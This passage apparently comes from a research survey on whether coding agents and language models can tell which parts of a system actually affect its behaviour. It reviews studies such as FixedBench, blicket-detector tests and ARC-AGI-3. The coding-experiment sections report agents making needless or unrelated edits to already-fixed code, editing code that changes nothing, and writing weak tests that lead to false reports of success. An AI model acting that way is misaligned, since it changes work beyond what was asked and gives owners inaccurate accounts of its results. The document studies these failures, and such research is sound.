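The owner of an endpoint can warn its users with a header, a line of information sent with a web server's reply. *The Deprecation HTTP Response Header Field* (Dalal and Wilde, 2025) defines a header that gives the date, past or future, from which the owner considers the endpoint deprecated. Deprecation doesn't change how the endpoint behaves. *The Sunset HTTP Header Field* (Wilde, 2019) defines a second header for the date when the endpoint is likely to stop responding. In an example from the 2025 standard, an endpoint became deprecated in June 2023 and had a sunset date a year later.

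Both standards tell developers to treat the headers as hints. The owner may postpone or cancel the shutdown, and an intermediary between the server and the client may have inserted the Sunset header. A missing header is even weaker evidence, because an owner can announce the retirement of a whole service only on its home page, so clients that contact any other address get no warning.

According to Wilde, the definitive test of whether an endpoint is available is to try using it. But an agent also needs to know whether using it will have the intended effect. Suppose a company's app reads customer addresses from version 2 of a service, while version 1 still accepts updates and stores them in an old database. An agent that sends a new address to version 1 receives a success message, but the app still shows the old address. Reading the address back through version 1 would not reveal the problem,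 because it would return the new address. The agent has to check in the app or through version 2.

Before shutting down an old endpoint for good, some owners schedule brownouts, short periods in which they deliberately make it fail. The first might last ten minutes and later ones several hours. A brownout is a scream test with an announced end, and it finds clients whose developers missed or ignored the warnings. An agent that tries the endpoint during a brownout may wrongly conclude that the owner has already retired it. A successful request an hour later is also weak evidence that the endpoint will still work next week.

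An attacker can still use an old endpoint that the product no longer needs. Cloudflare's *What is the OWASP API Security Top 10?* describes the security organization OWASP's list of the main security risks for APIs, the interfaces through which programs use one another's services. The 2023 edition includes "improper inventory management". *Improper Inventory Management*, a guide to that entry, explains that attackers often get in through old versions that are still running without security updates or with weaker requirements. Another guide, also titled *Improper Inventory Management*, lists questions that the owner should be able to answer about each API host, including whether it is for production or testing and who should have access to it.

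An agent that fixes a security hole in version 2 might confirm that the fix works but leave the same hole open in version 1. Although version 1 no longer affects the app, it still affects who can read customer data.

### Settings that programs ignore or read late

Research on configuration suggests that silent failures like the one in the OpenSSH example are common. *Do Not Blame Users for Misconfigurations* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) described configuration errors as a major cause of system failures. Such errors can make a program crash, hang or fail silently. The paper argued that developers too readily blame users for these errors. It presented a tool that infers a program's requirements for its settings from the source code, so that developers can add checks and error messages.

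Some settings have no effect unless a second setting is switched on. A limit on the size of a log file, for example, does nothing if the program isn't writing to a file. The value is valid and the program has read it, so checking the spelling or printing the configuration doesn't reveal the problem. An agent would have to find the code that uses the value and check under what conditions that code runs.

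Other settings take effect only when something fails. In *Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2016) studied settings that a program doesn't need when it starts, especially those that control how it handles failures. Many programs don't check these values at startup. If an administrator mistypes the address of a backup server, the program works until the main server fails, and then it can't reach the backup. The researchers caught more than 75% of the real errors they tested by running, at startup, a safe imitation of the code that would later use each value.

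A clean restart or a sentinel change is therefore poor evidence about whether a setting of this kind is live, because no effect should appear while everything is working. To see an effect, an agent would have to cause the failure, preferably on a test copy.

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2020) report in *Testing Configuration Changes in Context to Prevent Production Failures* that companies running large online services change settings hundreds of times a day. They found that checking only the values misses changes that make the code fail, so they run a program's tests with the settings intended for production. This is better at catching harmful changes than changes that have no effect, because a test that passed before will normally still pass if the program ignores the new setting.

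Source code can also give the wrong value for a setting that is live. X's published code includes a factor that lowers the ranking of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow. Its default is 0.75, but X can override it in production, so Bekavac and Mayer could establish what the factor does but not how strongly it applies. An agent that edited the default in such a system might have no effect on its behavior.

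### Coding agents that remove dead code

Both Google and Meta now use AI for some of this work. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025) describes using it to remove old experiment flags, which are switches that let Google test a new version of a feature. When an experiment ends, developers should remove its flag and the code for the losing version. Leaving such code in place also carries risks, as the trading firm Knight Capital discovered in 2012.

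Google's experiment system identifies stale flags by listing those whose value has not changed for a long time. The AI then finds and deletes the code that refers to each flag, removes any other code that is dead as a result, and updates the tests. An unchanged value is only a rule of thumb for staleness, since an emergency switch may keep the same value for years and still be essential.

At Meta, developers can assign dead-code removal and other routine jobs to an agent called RACER. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that RACER was completing about 3,000 code changes a week, 59% of them without human revisions. RACER works in an isolated environment and tries again if the build, the tests or the static analysis fail. Those checks would catch the deletion of a function that other code calls directly, but could miss the deletion of one that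 a program looks up by name at runtime.

Some of these changes reach Meta's codebase without human review. A separate system, RADAR, estimates the risk of each change and has a language model review it. The reviewer's list of safe kinds of change includes dead-code removal, so if the reviewer mistakes live code for dead code, it may treat a dangerous deletion as safe. Each type of RACER task must also have gone 60 days without causing a production incident before RADAR will approve its changes automatically.

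Engineers later undid changes that had gone through RADAR a third as often as other changes, and the rate of production incidents was one-fiftieth that of other changes. RADAR selects low-risk changes, so lower rates are to be expected even if the automated review added nothing. The rates are also weak evidence of whether the agent checks its targets. They would rise if RACER often deleted live code, but an edit that had no effect would cause no incident and give nobody a reason to undo it. And if developers mostly assign code that is already dead, an agent that never checks would do as well on these measures as one that always does.

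## Laboratory experiments: can models find which parts of an unfamiliar system matter?

In a laboratory experiment, unlike at Meta, the experimenters decide which parts of a system work, so they can mark every answer right or wrong. But because the model's task is to find the working parts, these experiments measure only how well it can tell live parts from inert ones when it is trying to, and not whether it would check during another task.

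### The blicket detector

The psychologists Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced the blicket detector in 2000 to study how young children learn about causes. The machine lights up when somebody places certain objects, called blickets, on it, and does nothing for other objects. In the versions for language models, the objects are little more than names in a text, so a model can't use general knowledge to work out which ones matter and has to experiment. An agent on a real server has clues such as file names and manuals, some of them misleading. The blicket task removes those clues, so it tests only how well a model learns from probes.

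Most experiments use one of two rules. Under the "any" rule, a single blicket is enough to turn the machine on. Under the "all" rule, every blicket must be on the machine at once. Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026), in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, describe a short run with five objects, A to E, in which A and B are the blickets and the "all" rule applies:

1. The agent places A on the machine, which stays off.
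2. It tries B alone, and the machine stays off.
3. It places A and B together, and the machine turns on.
4. It removes A, and the machine turns off.

After the second step both blickets look inert, because each is live only while the other is present. An agent that ruled them out at that point would never find the answer. The paper adds that the agent must still test C, D and E, but those tests are useful only if some other rule might apply. If the two rules are the only possibilities, the third step already gives the answer, because A and B could not have turned the machine on if C were also required.

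The agent could instead start with all five objects on the machine and remove them one at a time. This works well under the "all" rule, since removing either A or B turns the machine off. Under the "any" rule, removing one blicket changes nothing because the other keeps the machine on, like the second password method on the OpenSSH server. Removing parts one at a time therefore misses causes that have a backup. Adding them one at a time misses causes that work only in combination, so an agent that doesn't know which situation it faces should try both.

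### Rules that change or misfire

Alderete and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is well behind today's best models. The model could take 50 actions when there were three objects and 75 when there were five. It identified the blickets and the rule in every run when the rule was fixed and reliable, so the researchers made the machine harder to understand.

In one version, the machine at first needed A and B together to turn on, but after the third activation the rule changed without notice and it needed C alone. The model gave the right answer in 96 of 110 runs. In 12 of the 14 failures, it had stopped testing right after the third activation, before it could see the change. When it kept testing, it was right in 79 of 81 runs. Most of the errors therefore came from relying on test results that were accurate when the model got them but out of date by the time it answered.

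The model had more trouble when the new rule required C, D and E together. It solved 22 of the 30 runs in which it saw evidence of the change. In the other eight it named all five objects, wrongly counting A and B as live after they had become inert. With a written procedure for testing single objects, then combinations, then reviewing the evidence and verifying its conclusion, the model solved 31 of 33 such runs. But it also stopped right after the change more often, in 14 of 50 runs, so its accuracy over all runs was no better (68%, against 70% without the procedure). The researchers then added a monitor that alerted the model when a rule seemed to have stopped working, which cut these premature answers to 3 in 50 and raised overall accuracy to 90%.

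Neither aid helped when the machine was unreliable. The right pair of objects turned it on only 70% of the time, and accuracy was between 73% and 77% with or without the aids. The monitor usually detected that the machine was unreliable, but the model couldn't tell a blicket that had failed to work from an object that never works. Repeating each test would have helped, because the failures were independent. The right pair fails a single test 30% of the time, but fails three in a row less than 3% of the time.

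In a fourth version, the order of the objects mattered, as the order of files does in OpenSSH. With four objects and 100 actions, the model succeeded in 20% of runs without the aids and 30% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Agents scored near the maximum in an earlier five-object version, so the difficulty depends heavily on the setup.

### Choosing tests and watching somebody else's

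*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) compared six language models with 306 adults on a version with four objects, two of them live. The models chose their own tests, as did a third of the adults, who stopped when they felt ready. The table gives the share that correctly identified both the live objects and the rule. Each figure is based on 51 adults or 24 runs of a model.

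| | "Any" rule | "All" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who chose their own tests | 94% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 96% | 63% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 42% |
| o4-mini | 75% | 25% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 46% | 4% |

Everyone did worse under the "all" rule. An object that turns the machine on by itself must be live, but when a pair turns it on, either object might be responsible, or both might be necessary. Adults ran 9.6 tests on average under the "all" rule and 6.4 under the "any" rule. Four objects make only 15 combinations, so testing them all would always be enough to find the answer.

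The gap matches an earlier finding by GX-Chen and colleagues (2025), as summarized by Alderete and colleagues, that language models reliably inferred "any" rules but failed on "all" rules. Human adults share this bias. An agent with it would tend to look for a single setting responsible for an outcome and overlook cases where two must change together.

Samiei and colleagues conclude that models still lag behind the "top-performing" people on all rules. But they defined that group as the participants with perfect scores, so no model could have beaten it. GPT-5 did considerably better than the average adult.

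The other adults did not control the evidence they saw. One group watched tests that a partner had freely chosen. Another group proposed tests but saw the results of a partner's tests instead. Under the "all" rule, 69% of those who chose their own tests named the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched and 12% of those who only proposed tests. Planning a test therefore seems to help little unless the planner also sees its result.

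The experiment can't establish the paper's further claim that models don't consistently benefit from choosing their own tests, because no model took part in the other two conditions. Comparing models across all three conditions would be useful, since agents often work from logs of tests that somebody else ran.

### Tests that can only confirm

An agent can run many tests and learn little if its guess and the alternatives all predict the same results. One example is the root login that BinaryLane's server would have refused anyway. The habit of choosing tests that fit one's guess is a form of confirmation bias. The psychologist Peter Wason studied it in 1960 with a number game, and *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted the game for language models.

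The model sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule. In each of 45 rounds, it guesses the rule, proposes three more numbers and learns whether they fit. Suppose the first three are 79, 43 and 31, and the model guesses that all the numbers must be prime, but they only need to be positive. Testing 89, 67 and 2 won't reveal the mistake, because those numbers fit both rules. Testing 8, 6 and 4 will, because they fit the hidden rule but aren't prime.

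The researchers tested eight models, three of them both with and without extended reasoning, and counted how often a proposed test went against the model's current guess. About one in eight tests did so for Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning, compared with about two in five for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most successful model. Gemini found the rule in 73% of games, while the least successful model, Qwen3-8B without extended reasoning, found it in 6%.

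Models that more often chose tests that went against their guesses also solved more games, but this doesn't explain all the differences in success rates. Extended reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 41%, even though a smaller share of the model's tests then went against its guesses.

Jhaveri and colleagues tried two remedies that psychologists had developed for people. The first prompt told the model to pick a property of its last example and construct one with the opposite property. The second asked for two rules at once, one for the numbers that fit and one for those that don't. With extended reasoning, the prompts raised average success from 42% to about 56%. Without it, the first prompt raised the average from 19% to 25%, and the second lowered it to 13%.

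The first prompt also helped in the blicket task, where Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning improved from 57% to 86%, although QwQ-32B gained only two percentage points. The researchers then trained Qwen3 models on tests that the models had proposed in the number game when given this prompt. The trained models did better on the blicket task without the prompt, though not as well as untrained models that received it. This is some evidence that a trained habit of looking for counterexamples can carry over to a different task.

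A test that fits the guess can still refute it if the true rule is narrower, as Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987. An agent that believes a setting applies to every user can discover an exception by trying more users, even though it expects each attempt to work. The hidden rules in the number game were generally broad, so the experiment probably makes tests that fit the guess look less useful than they would be in some real jobs.

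### Links that are not there

A blicket detector has only one outcome, while the parts of most computer systems also affect one another. In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to draw the causal graph of an invented system with four to seven variables and five to nine arrows. Each model first received 15 to 50 rows of observations. In one condition, it could then intervene by setting a variable to a chosen value and collecting more data. It was allowed the smallest number of interventions that could settle the direction of every arrow, plus up to two extra.

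The researchers compared the models with PC, a long-established statistical algorithm, and with a program that drew arrows at random. They added a simple rule to PC for choosing interventions. The overall score in the table combines precision (the share of submitted arrows that are correct) with recall (the share of true arrows that the agent found).

| | Score from observation alone | Score with interventions | Precision with interventions |
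|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 13.6% | 42.7% | 66.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.1% | 31.7% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.6% | 22.9% | 36.3% |
| Random arrows | 23.6% | 23.6% | 35.0% |

Being able to intervene tripled PC's score but did not improve either model's. Nearly two-thirds of the arrows that the models submitted were wrong, about the same share as for random arrows. Some were real links drawn backward, and others were links that didn't exist. An agent that saw a nonexistent link in a server would take an inert setting for a live one. PC more often made the opposite error, submitting few arrows and leaving out many real ones.

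Tools for calculating correlations raised the models' precision to between 46% and 48%, but the models intervened less and found fewer of the true arrows, so both overall scores fell.

The models could not run code, so these results are better evidence of their unaided reasoning than of what an agent can do. A coding agent could run PC. Deb and colleagues also acknowledge that the test's graphs have so many arrows that random guessing scores well, and that each of its six difficulty levels has only eight systems. Sonnet beat PC on the two levels with the least data, where statistical methods are weakest.

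### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a set of video games from the ARC Prize Foundation, gives the model less help than the earlier experiments because it doesn't specify what to look for. The player sees a grid of colored squares and can choose from up to seven actions. It must discover what each action does, which objects matter and how to win. Later levels combine the mechanisms of earlier ones.

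The score also depends on how many actions the player takes. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that once the player exceeds the human baseline, the credit for a level falls with the square of the number of actions, so taking twice as many as the baseline earns a quarter of the credit. Each probe can therefore lower the score, but so can a long plan based on a wrong belief about the controls.

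When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

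These scores partly measure memory. On the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. With a harness that preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, compared with 62.7% on the standard setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that scores low on the standard setup may therefore have worked out what the controls do and then forgotten.

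With the second harness, GPT-6 Astra also took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline is the median number of actions taken by people who completed the level. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 100% with a harness of this type.

Smaller systems can do well too. The winner of this year's ARC-AGI-3 competition, which required programs to run offline, scored 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard using an openly available model on a single graphics card. This entry tests ideas about a game in short batches of actions and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the ideas it has ruled out. Such files can keep an agent from repeating a probe when the original result is no longer in its memory,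 although a null result from one level may not hold on the next.

The best models have thus largely mastered this type of discovery, but the games are simpler than most real systems. ARC Prize notes that the games' mechanisms are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. On a server, other users and programs also change things while an agent works. Another difference is that nobody can win these games without exploring, whereas an agent can edit a setting and report success without finding out whether the setting does anything.

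### Schema: a program that predicts each action

Schema, the harness that Zeng and colleagues built, makes an agent state its beliefs about a game in a form that the harness can check. It works in four steps, which the agent can repeat or reorder:

1. The agent writes a program that predicts what the game will show after each action.
2. The harness runs the program on every action recorded so far and lists the wrong predictions, which the agent uses to correct the program.
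3. The agent searches within the program for a series of actions that will reach a goal or test an uncertain rule. This uses up no actions in the game.
4. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time and compares each result with the prediction. At the first mismatch, it cancels the rest of the plan and returns control to the agent.

In one game, the program predicted that a key would stay orange, but an object whose effect the agent had not yet discovered turned it blue. At that point, the program correctly predicted the results of 138 of the 139 recorded actions. After the agent added the missing rule, the program predicted all 139 correctly, and a search found a 15-step solution.

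Under this method, a belief that a control is inert becomes a prediction that using it will change nothing, so any visible effect counts as a mismatch. But a program can match the whole record and still be wrong, for example if it treats a control as inert and the agent has tried that control only in situations where it does nothing.

On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% with Anthropic's ordinary coding harness and 99.2% with Schema. The weaker Claude Opus 4.8 went from 45.4% to 86.1%. Schema also helped on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules in which players lose lives for wrong answers. With Schema, GPT-6 Astra at medium reasoning effort won 19 of 21 games instead of 11 and lost 34 lives instead of 96.

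In a deterministic game, an agent can practically compare the whole screen with its prediction. On a busy server, logs and connections change constantly for unrelated reasons, so an exact comparison would interrupt almost every plan. The agent would have to predict something narrower, such as which login methods the server will offer after a reload.

To test which parts of Schema mattered, Zeng and colleagues removed them one at a time and ran Opus 4.8 on the ten games that took people the most actions. The full version scored 72.9%. It scored 58.8% with written notes in place of the program, 59.2% without the search, and 62.3% without the check against past actions. The score fell furthest, to 52.4%, when the agent no longer compared predicted and actual results after each action, so plans continued after a wrong prediction. In one game, the agent assumed that it could reuse refueling stations,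 but each worked only once. Its plan ran for 42 more actions after the first mismatch, led back to a station that no longer worked, and ended when the fuel ran out. Across the ten games, 58% of actions in this version came after a prediction in the same plan had failed.

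## Experiments on code: fixed bugs, unused functions and shadowed modules

Unlike the models in the laboratory experiments, a coding agent usually has another task, such as fixing a bug, and must decide for itself whether to check anything first. Researchers have tested whether agents check by giving them outdated bug reports, code that never runs and files that take the place of others.

### Bugs that somebody has already fixed

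A bug report can go stale because a developer fixed the bug while working on something else, or because two users reported the same bug. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, cite an estimate that duplicates can account for up to 49% of bug reports. They built a benchmark, FixedBench, to test whether agents notice that a reported bug has already been fixed.

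FixedBench uses 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. Each comes with the developers' repair and with tests that show whether the bug is gone. The researchers applied the repair before giving the agent the original bug report, so the right response was to leave the program alone. Agents could add tests, comments or documentation without penalty, but any other change to the code counted as a failure.

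Checking was easy in the main experiment because the agent could run the project immediately and the latest commit was the fix itself. Even so, the five models made needless edits in 35% to 65% of tasks. Newer models have since replaced all five.

The researchers then varied the instructions for two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini. The table gives the share of tasks in which each model correctly left the code alone.

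| Instructions | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report and nothing else | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it, or report that it is gone and change nothing | 80.5% | 88.5% |

The third prompt tells the agent to run a probe, because reproducing a bug means triggering it and watching it happen. This instruction made no difference to Sonnet and made GPT-5.4 mini worse. Both models improved only when the prompt also listed doing nothing as an acceptable result. None of the prompts noticeably reduced the models' success on the original tasks, where the bug was still present.

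Harder conditions made needless edits more common. When the researchers removed the version history and left the agent to install the project's software, Sonnet left the code alone in 50% of tasks and GPT-5.4 mini in 52.5%. The fourth prompt raised these figures to 73% and 85%. In another variant, the project already contained a correct test for the bug, so an agent that ran the test would see it pass. When given only the bug report, the two models still made needless edits in 27% and 30% of those tasks.

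Raising GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning effort from the lowest of four levels to the highest increased the share of tasks in which it left the code alone only from 61.5% to 65.8%, which could be chance. The share was 60.5% in the main experiment, which also used the highest level, so two runs at the same level differed by more than the lowest and highest levels did.

### What the agents knew when they edited

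To find out why agents made these edits, Gloaguen and colleagues analyzed the commands that Sonnet ran. They read 50 runs, defined ten types of behavior and had another model label the runs. When checked against human labels, about 80% of the model's labels were correct, and it found 75% of the labels that people had assigned.

When Sonnet received only the bug report, it looked at the version history in 64% of the runs where it correctly left the code alone and in 31% of the runs where it made needless edits. It tried to reproduce the bug before making any edits in 49% of the correct runs and 30% of the runs with needless edits. These differences alone don't show that checking caused the better decisions, since the bugs that are easiest to check may also be the easiest to judge.

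The comparison between prompts is better evidence, because the researchers chose which prompt each run received. When told to reproduce the bug, Sonnet recognized that it was already fixed in 79.5% of runs, up from 68%, but left the code alone no more often. Adding the option to do nothing raised recognition only slightly, to 81%, but increased the share of tasks in which Sonnet left the code alone from 65.5% to 80.5%. So in many of its failures, Sonnet had run the probe and read the result correctly but still edited the code.

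In 87% of the runs with needless edits, Sonnet changed code unrelated to the reported bug. In 47%, it made an edit that did not affect the program's behavior, although the labels for this category were the least reliable.

An undated post by ETH SRI Lab, the research group behind FixedBench, describes a separate test with 235 tasks, most of them from newer and less popular projects. GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone in 24% of these tasks with ordinary instructions, in 30% when told to reproduce the bug first, and in 77% when it could also decline to make a change. Offering the option to change nothing therefore helped on both sets of tasks, but the reproduction prompt did no harm this time. In one run, GLM-5 discovered that an earlier change had fixed the reported bug, then edited unrelated code to fix a bug that did not exist.

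### Half-fixed bugs

Permission to do nothing can also make an agent give up on a bug that still exists. To test this, Gloaguen and colleagues applied failed repairs by a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, to the code in 150 tasks, so an agent had to notice that the bug was still there.

With only the bug report, Sonnet wrongly changed nothing in 71% of these tasks and GPT-5.4 mini in 77%. With the prompt that had worked best on fixed bugs, these rates rose to 81% and 94%. Neither model solved more than 9% of the tasks under either prompt, though they had solved 27% and 24% of the same tasks without the failed repair in place. The tasks were already hard, since GPT-5 nano had failed all of them, but its failed repairs made them much harder.

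A null result may explain some of these failures. If a partial repair handles the example in the bug report but not other inputs, an agent that tries only that example will see no error and may conclude that the bug is gone. A recent repair in the version history can mislead an agent in the same way, because the repair may not have worked.

With only the bug report, both models left the code alone more often when it was still broken than when it was fixed. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks differ, but it suggests that the decision to edit depended little on whether the code needed it. The best prompt made both models leave the code alone more often, by 16 and 28 percentage points when it was already fixed and by 11 and 16 points when it was still broken. The prompt therefore improved their judgment somewhat, but it also made them miss more bugs.

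Gloaguen and colleagues call the habit of making unnecessary edits "action bias" and suggest that it comes from training. Coding models learn partly by trial and error on practice tasks, nearly all of which require a change to the code, so a model may learn that success means submitting a change. This would explain why it helped to tell models that leaving the code unchanged could count as success, and why more reasoning didn't help.

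It remains a hypothesis, because the researchers didn't train a model to test it. An agent given only a bug report might also reasonably assume that the owner wants a change. And a general bias toward action doesn't explain why the same agents so often left broken code alone. A direct test would train two copies of a model, only one of them on tasks where the right answer is to change nothing, and compare them on both fixed and half-fixed bugs.

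### Needless edits in ordinary repairs

Agents make fewer unneeded edits when the bug is real. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, examined 7,660 successful repairs by 18 recent models. They divided each repair into blocks of changed lines, undid one block at a time and reran the task's tests. They counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed without it.

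On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 11% of the code blocks in an agent's repair were unneeded, compared with 14% in the developers' repairs. On a set of longer tasks, both figures were about 20%. The agents' repairs on SWE-bench Verified were more than twice as long as the developers', mostly because the agents added tests and documentation.

The comparison with developers depends on the measure. When Goel and colleagues also counted a block as needed if it had the same effect as the developers' repair, the developers were ahead by 4.5 percentage points. That measure favors the developers because it uses their repair as the standard.

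The researchers ran the changed code on specially written inputs and found that 89% of the unneeded blocks changed what the program did, for example by raising a new error. These blocks were live, though not for the reported bug. Only about one code block in a hundred had no effect that the researchers could find.

That low figure is weak evidence of how often agents choose an inert intervention point, because the study included only successful repairs. If an agent edited only a function that the program never calls, the tests would fail and the study would exclude the run. The study does show that agents leave few inert edits in successful repairs.

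Goel and colleagues also tried to remove the unneeded code automatically, using only tests that the agent could see. Undoing each block and rerunning those tests caught 67% of the unneeded code. But more than half of what this method removed was needed, and about one repair in nine stopped working. The visible tests didn't exercise the needed blocks, so undoing them didn't change the test results. When they instead asked the agent to review its own changes, it caught only 36% of the unneeded code, but about two-thirds of what it removed was unneeded.

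### Recognizing dead code

Before editing a function, an agent should know whether the program uses it. Reachability analysis can help, but an agent may also try to judge by reading the code. *DCE-LLM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models do this with short Python and Java programs from programming contests.

They distinguished two kinds of dead code. Unused code may run, but nothing uses its result. Unreachable code never runs. In one of their examples, a program adds fixed text to whatever the user types and then checks whether the result is empty. The result can never be empty, so the lines meant for that case are unreachable.

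GPT-4o identified 47% of the programs with unused code and 83% of those with unreachable code. It also reported dead code in 29% of the programs that had none. Most of the other general models identified fewer of the programs with unused code. The exception was CodeLlama-7B, which identified 96% of them, but only because it reported dead code in nearly every program.

One likely reason for the gap is that a reader can often recognize unreachable code from a single impossible condition, but must check the rest of the program to establish that a value is unused. Conventional tools showed the opposite pattern. They detect unused code so reliably that Chen and colleagues used their output as the answer key, but the tools found only 6% of the unreachable code. A system that the team trained for the task found 94% of the unused code and 96% of the unreachable code.

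These results are a poor guide to what agents can do today. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers inserted the unreachable code, following set patterns. The programs were also much shorter than most software projects, where the only call to a function may be in another file. A current agent can search every file for calls and run the conventional tools.

A newer experiment is closer to an agent's work, though its test is less direct. In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) rewrote software projects without changing their behavior, then asked agents to fix bugs in them. Two of the 14 types of rewrite planted decoys. One added a method (a function that belongs to a larger unit of code) that nothing calls, with a name that appears in the bug report. An agent that searches the project for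 that name will find the dead method as well as any live code.

The researchers tested four models with two harnesses on 54 tasks from two benchmarks. The rewrites lowered the success rate by at most 6.7 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant in six of 16 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. Agents also needed up to 10% more steps. But each version of a project used three types of rewrite chosen at random, so only about 40% of versions could contain a decoy, and the decoys' share of the drop is unknown. An experiment with only the dead methods would measure their effect.

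Mahmud and colleagues had to limit each planted name to ten files because, when there were more decoys, agents often noticed the strange code and restored the project to its earlier state.

### Fixes in the wrong layer

Live code can still be the wrong place for a repair. *OmniCode* (Sonwane, Tu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 100 failed repairs of Python projects by type of mistake. One type, "wrong layer", covers repairs that change the wrong component or address a symptom instead of its cause. It includes relying on settings that are "never wired", meaning that nothing connects them to the program's behavior. It also includes changing a helper function when the code that calls it is at fault, and making edits that do nothing.

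The paper reports a "significant number" of wrong-layer repairs, though the most common mistake was making unnecessary extra changes. Even an exact share would not show how often agents edit inert points, because the category also includes edits that have an effect in the wrong place. The researchers also collected failures on purpose, many of them from small models such as Llama 3 8B, and used a language model to sort them. The result is therefore evidence that agents make this mistake, but not of how often they make it.

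A related experiment in the same paper tested whether agents can detect a repair that doesn't work. Each agent had to write tests that would pass with the correct repair and fail with each of several failed repairs. The best score in any programming language was 25%, for DeepSeek-V3.1 on C++. Without the requirement to reject the failed repairs, the score would have been 44%. Agents often use their own tests to decide whether they have finished, so a test that accepts a failed repair can lead to a false report of success.

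Newer agents may write better tests. Those that Goel and colleagues studied added tests that caught 68% of the small bugs the researchers inserted into the repaired code. Catching these bugs is a different task from catching a plausible but mistaken repair, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

### Leaving old code in place

A repair often replaces old code, and if an agent leaves the old code in place, the program may keep using it. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) compared developers' repairs on SWE-bench Verified with those of five models. On tasks that all five models solved, the models removed on average between 65% and 72% of the lines that the developers removed. The tasks never asked for a deletion, and a repair can be correct without one.

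In 29% of the successful repairs, the model kept the code that the developers had removed and added a condition to bypass it, a pattern Ebrahimi and colleagues call "Guard-and-Go". In its most common form, the new condition handles the case in the bug report and the old code still handles everything else. The old code is then live for most inputs, and the next agent to work on the program has to work out which version applies in each case.

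To test deletion by itself, the researchers built CanItDelete, a set of 200 tasks in which a model receives a complete file and a request to remove something from it. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 79% of the tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol in 74% and the weakest of the 12 models in 18%. Most models usually failed by leaving some of the code behind. GPT-5.6 Sol more often removed everything it should have but damaged something else. When the researchers specified the exact lines to delete, GPT-5.6 Sol still succeeded in only 80.5% of the tasks, while Opus succeeded in 98% of those it attempted.

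The researchers chose the hardest deletions they could find, each spread over at least three separate places, so the failure rates would probably be lower in everyday work. Because the request identifies what to delete, CanItDelete measures whether a model can carry out a deletion, not whether it can recognize dead code.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also tried changing a model's training, which Gloaguen and colleagues did not. They added examples of deletions to a small model's training data, where they made up 0.7% of the total. The share of CanItDelete tasks in which the model left code behind fell from 80% to 67%. In about half of the improved cases, the model deleted the right code. In the rest, it removed everything it should have but also made changes it shouldn't have. This gives some support to the idea that habits such as action bias come from the mix of training examples. But the experiment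 tested a different habit in a single small model, and as with the prompts for half-fixed bugs, reducing one error increased the opposite one.

### Outdated interfaces

Developers of a software library sometimes replace a function and mark the old one as deprecated. A model that learned the old function in training may keep using it. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 270 changes to Python libraries, all from versions released after the models' training data ended. The changes included deprecated, modified and new functions. For each change, each model received a short description and wrote an example that used the updated function.

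With the description alone, 75% of the examples made some use of the update, and 43% of those ran without an error. When the model also received the current documentation, the figures rose to 93% and 66%. Asking the model to reason step by step and then check its own code raised the share that ran without an error to about 74%.

Deprecated functions were the easiest case. The documentation raised the share of examples that used the replacement from 59% to 95%. In many cases the replacement was older than the deprecation, so the models may already have been trained on it. The models had the most trouble with functions that kept their names but changed in some other way, such as the inputs they accept. Even with documentation, only 58% of the examples that adopted such a change ran.

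With documentation and self-checking, the models ignored the update in 195 of nearly 3,000 examples, and they simply used the old function in only about 32 of those. Models given current documentation therefore seldom used an outdated function, although they often used the new one incorrectly.

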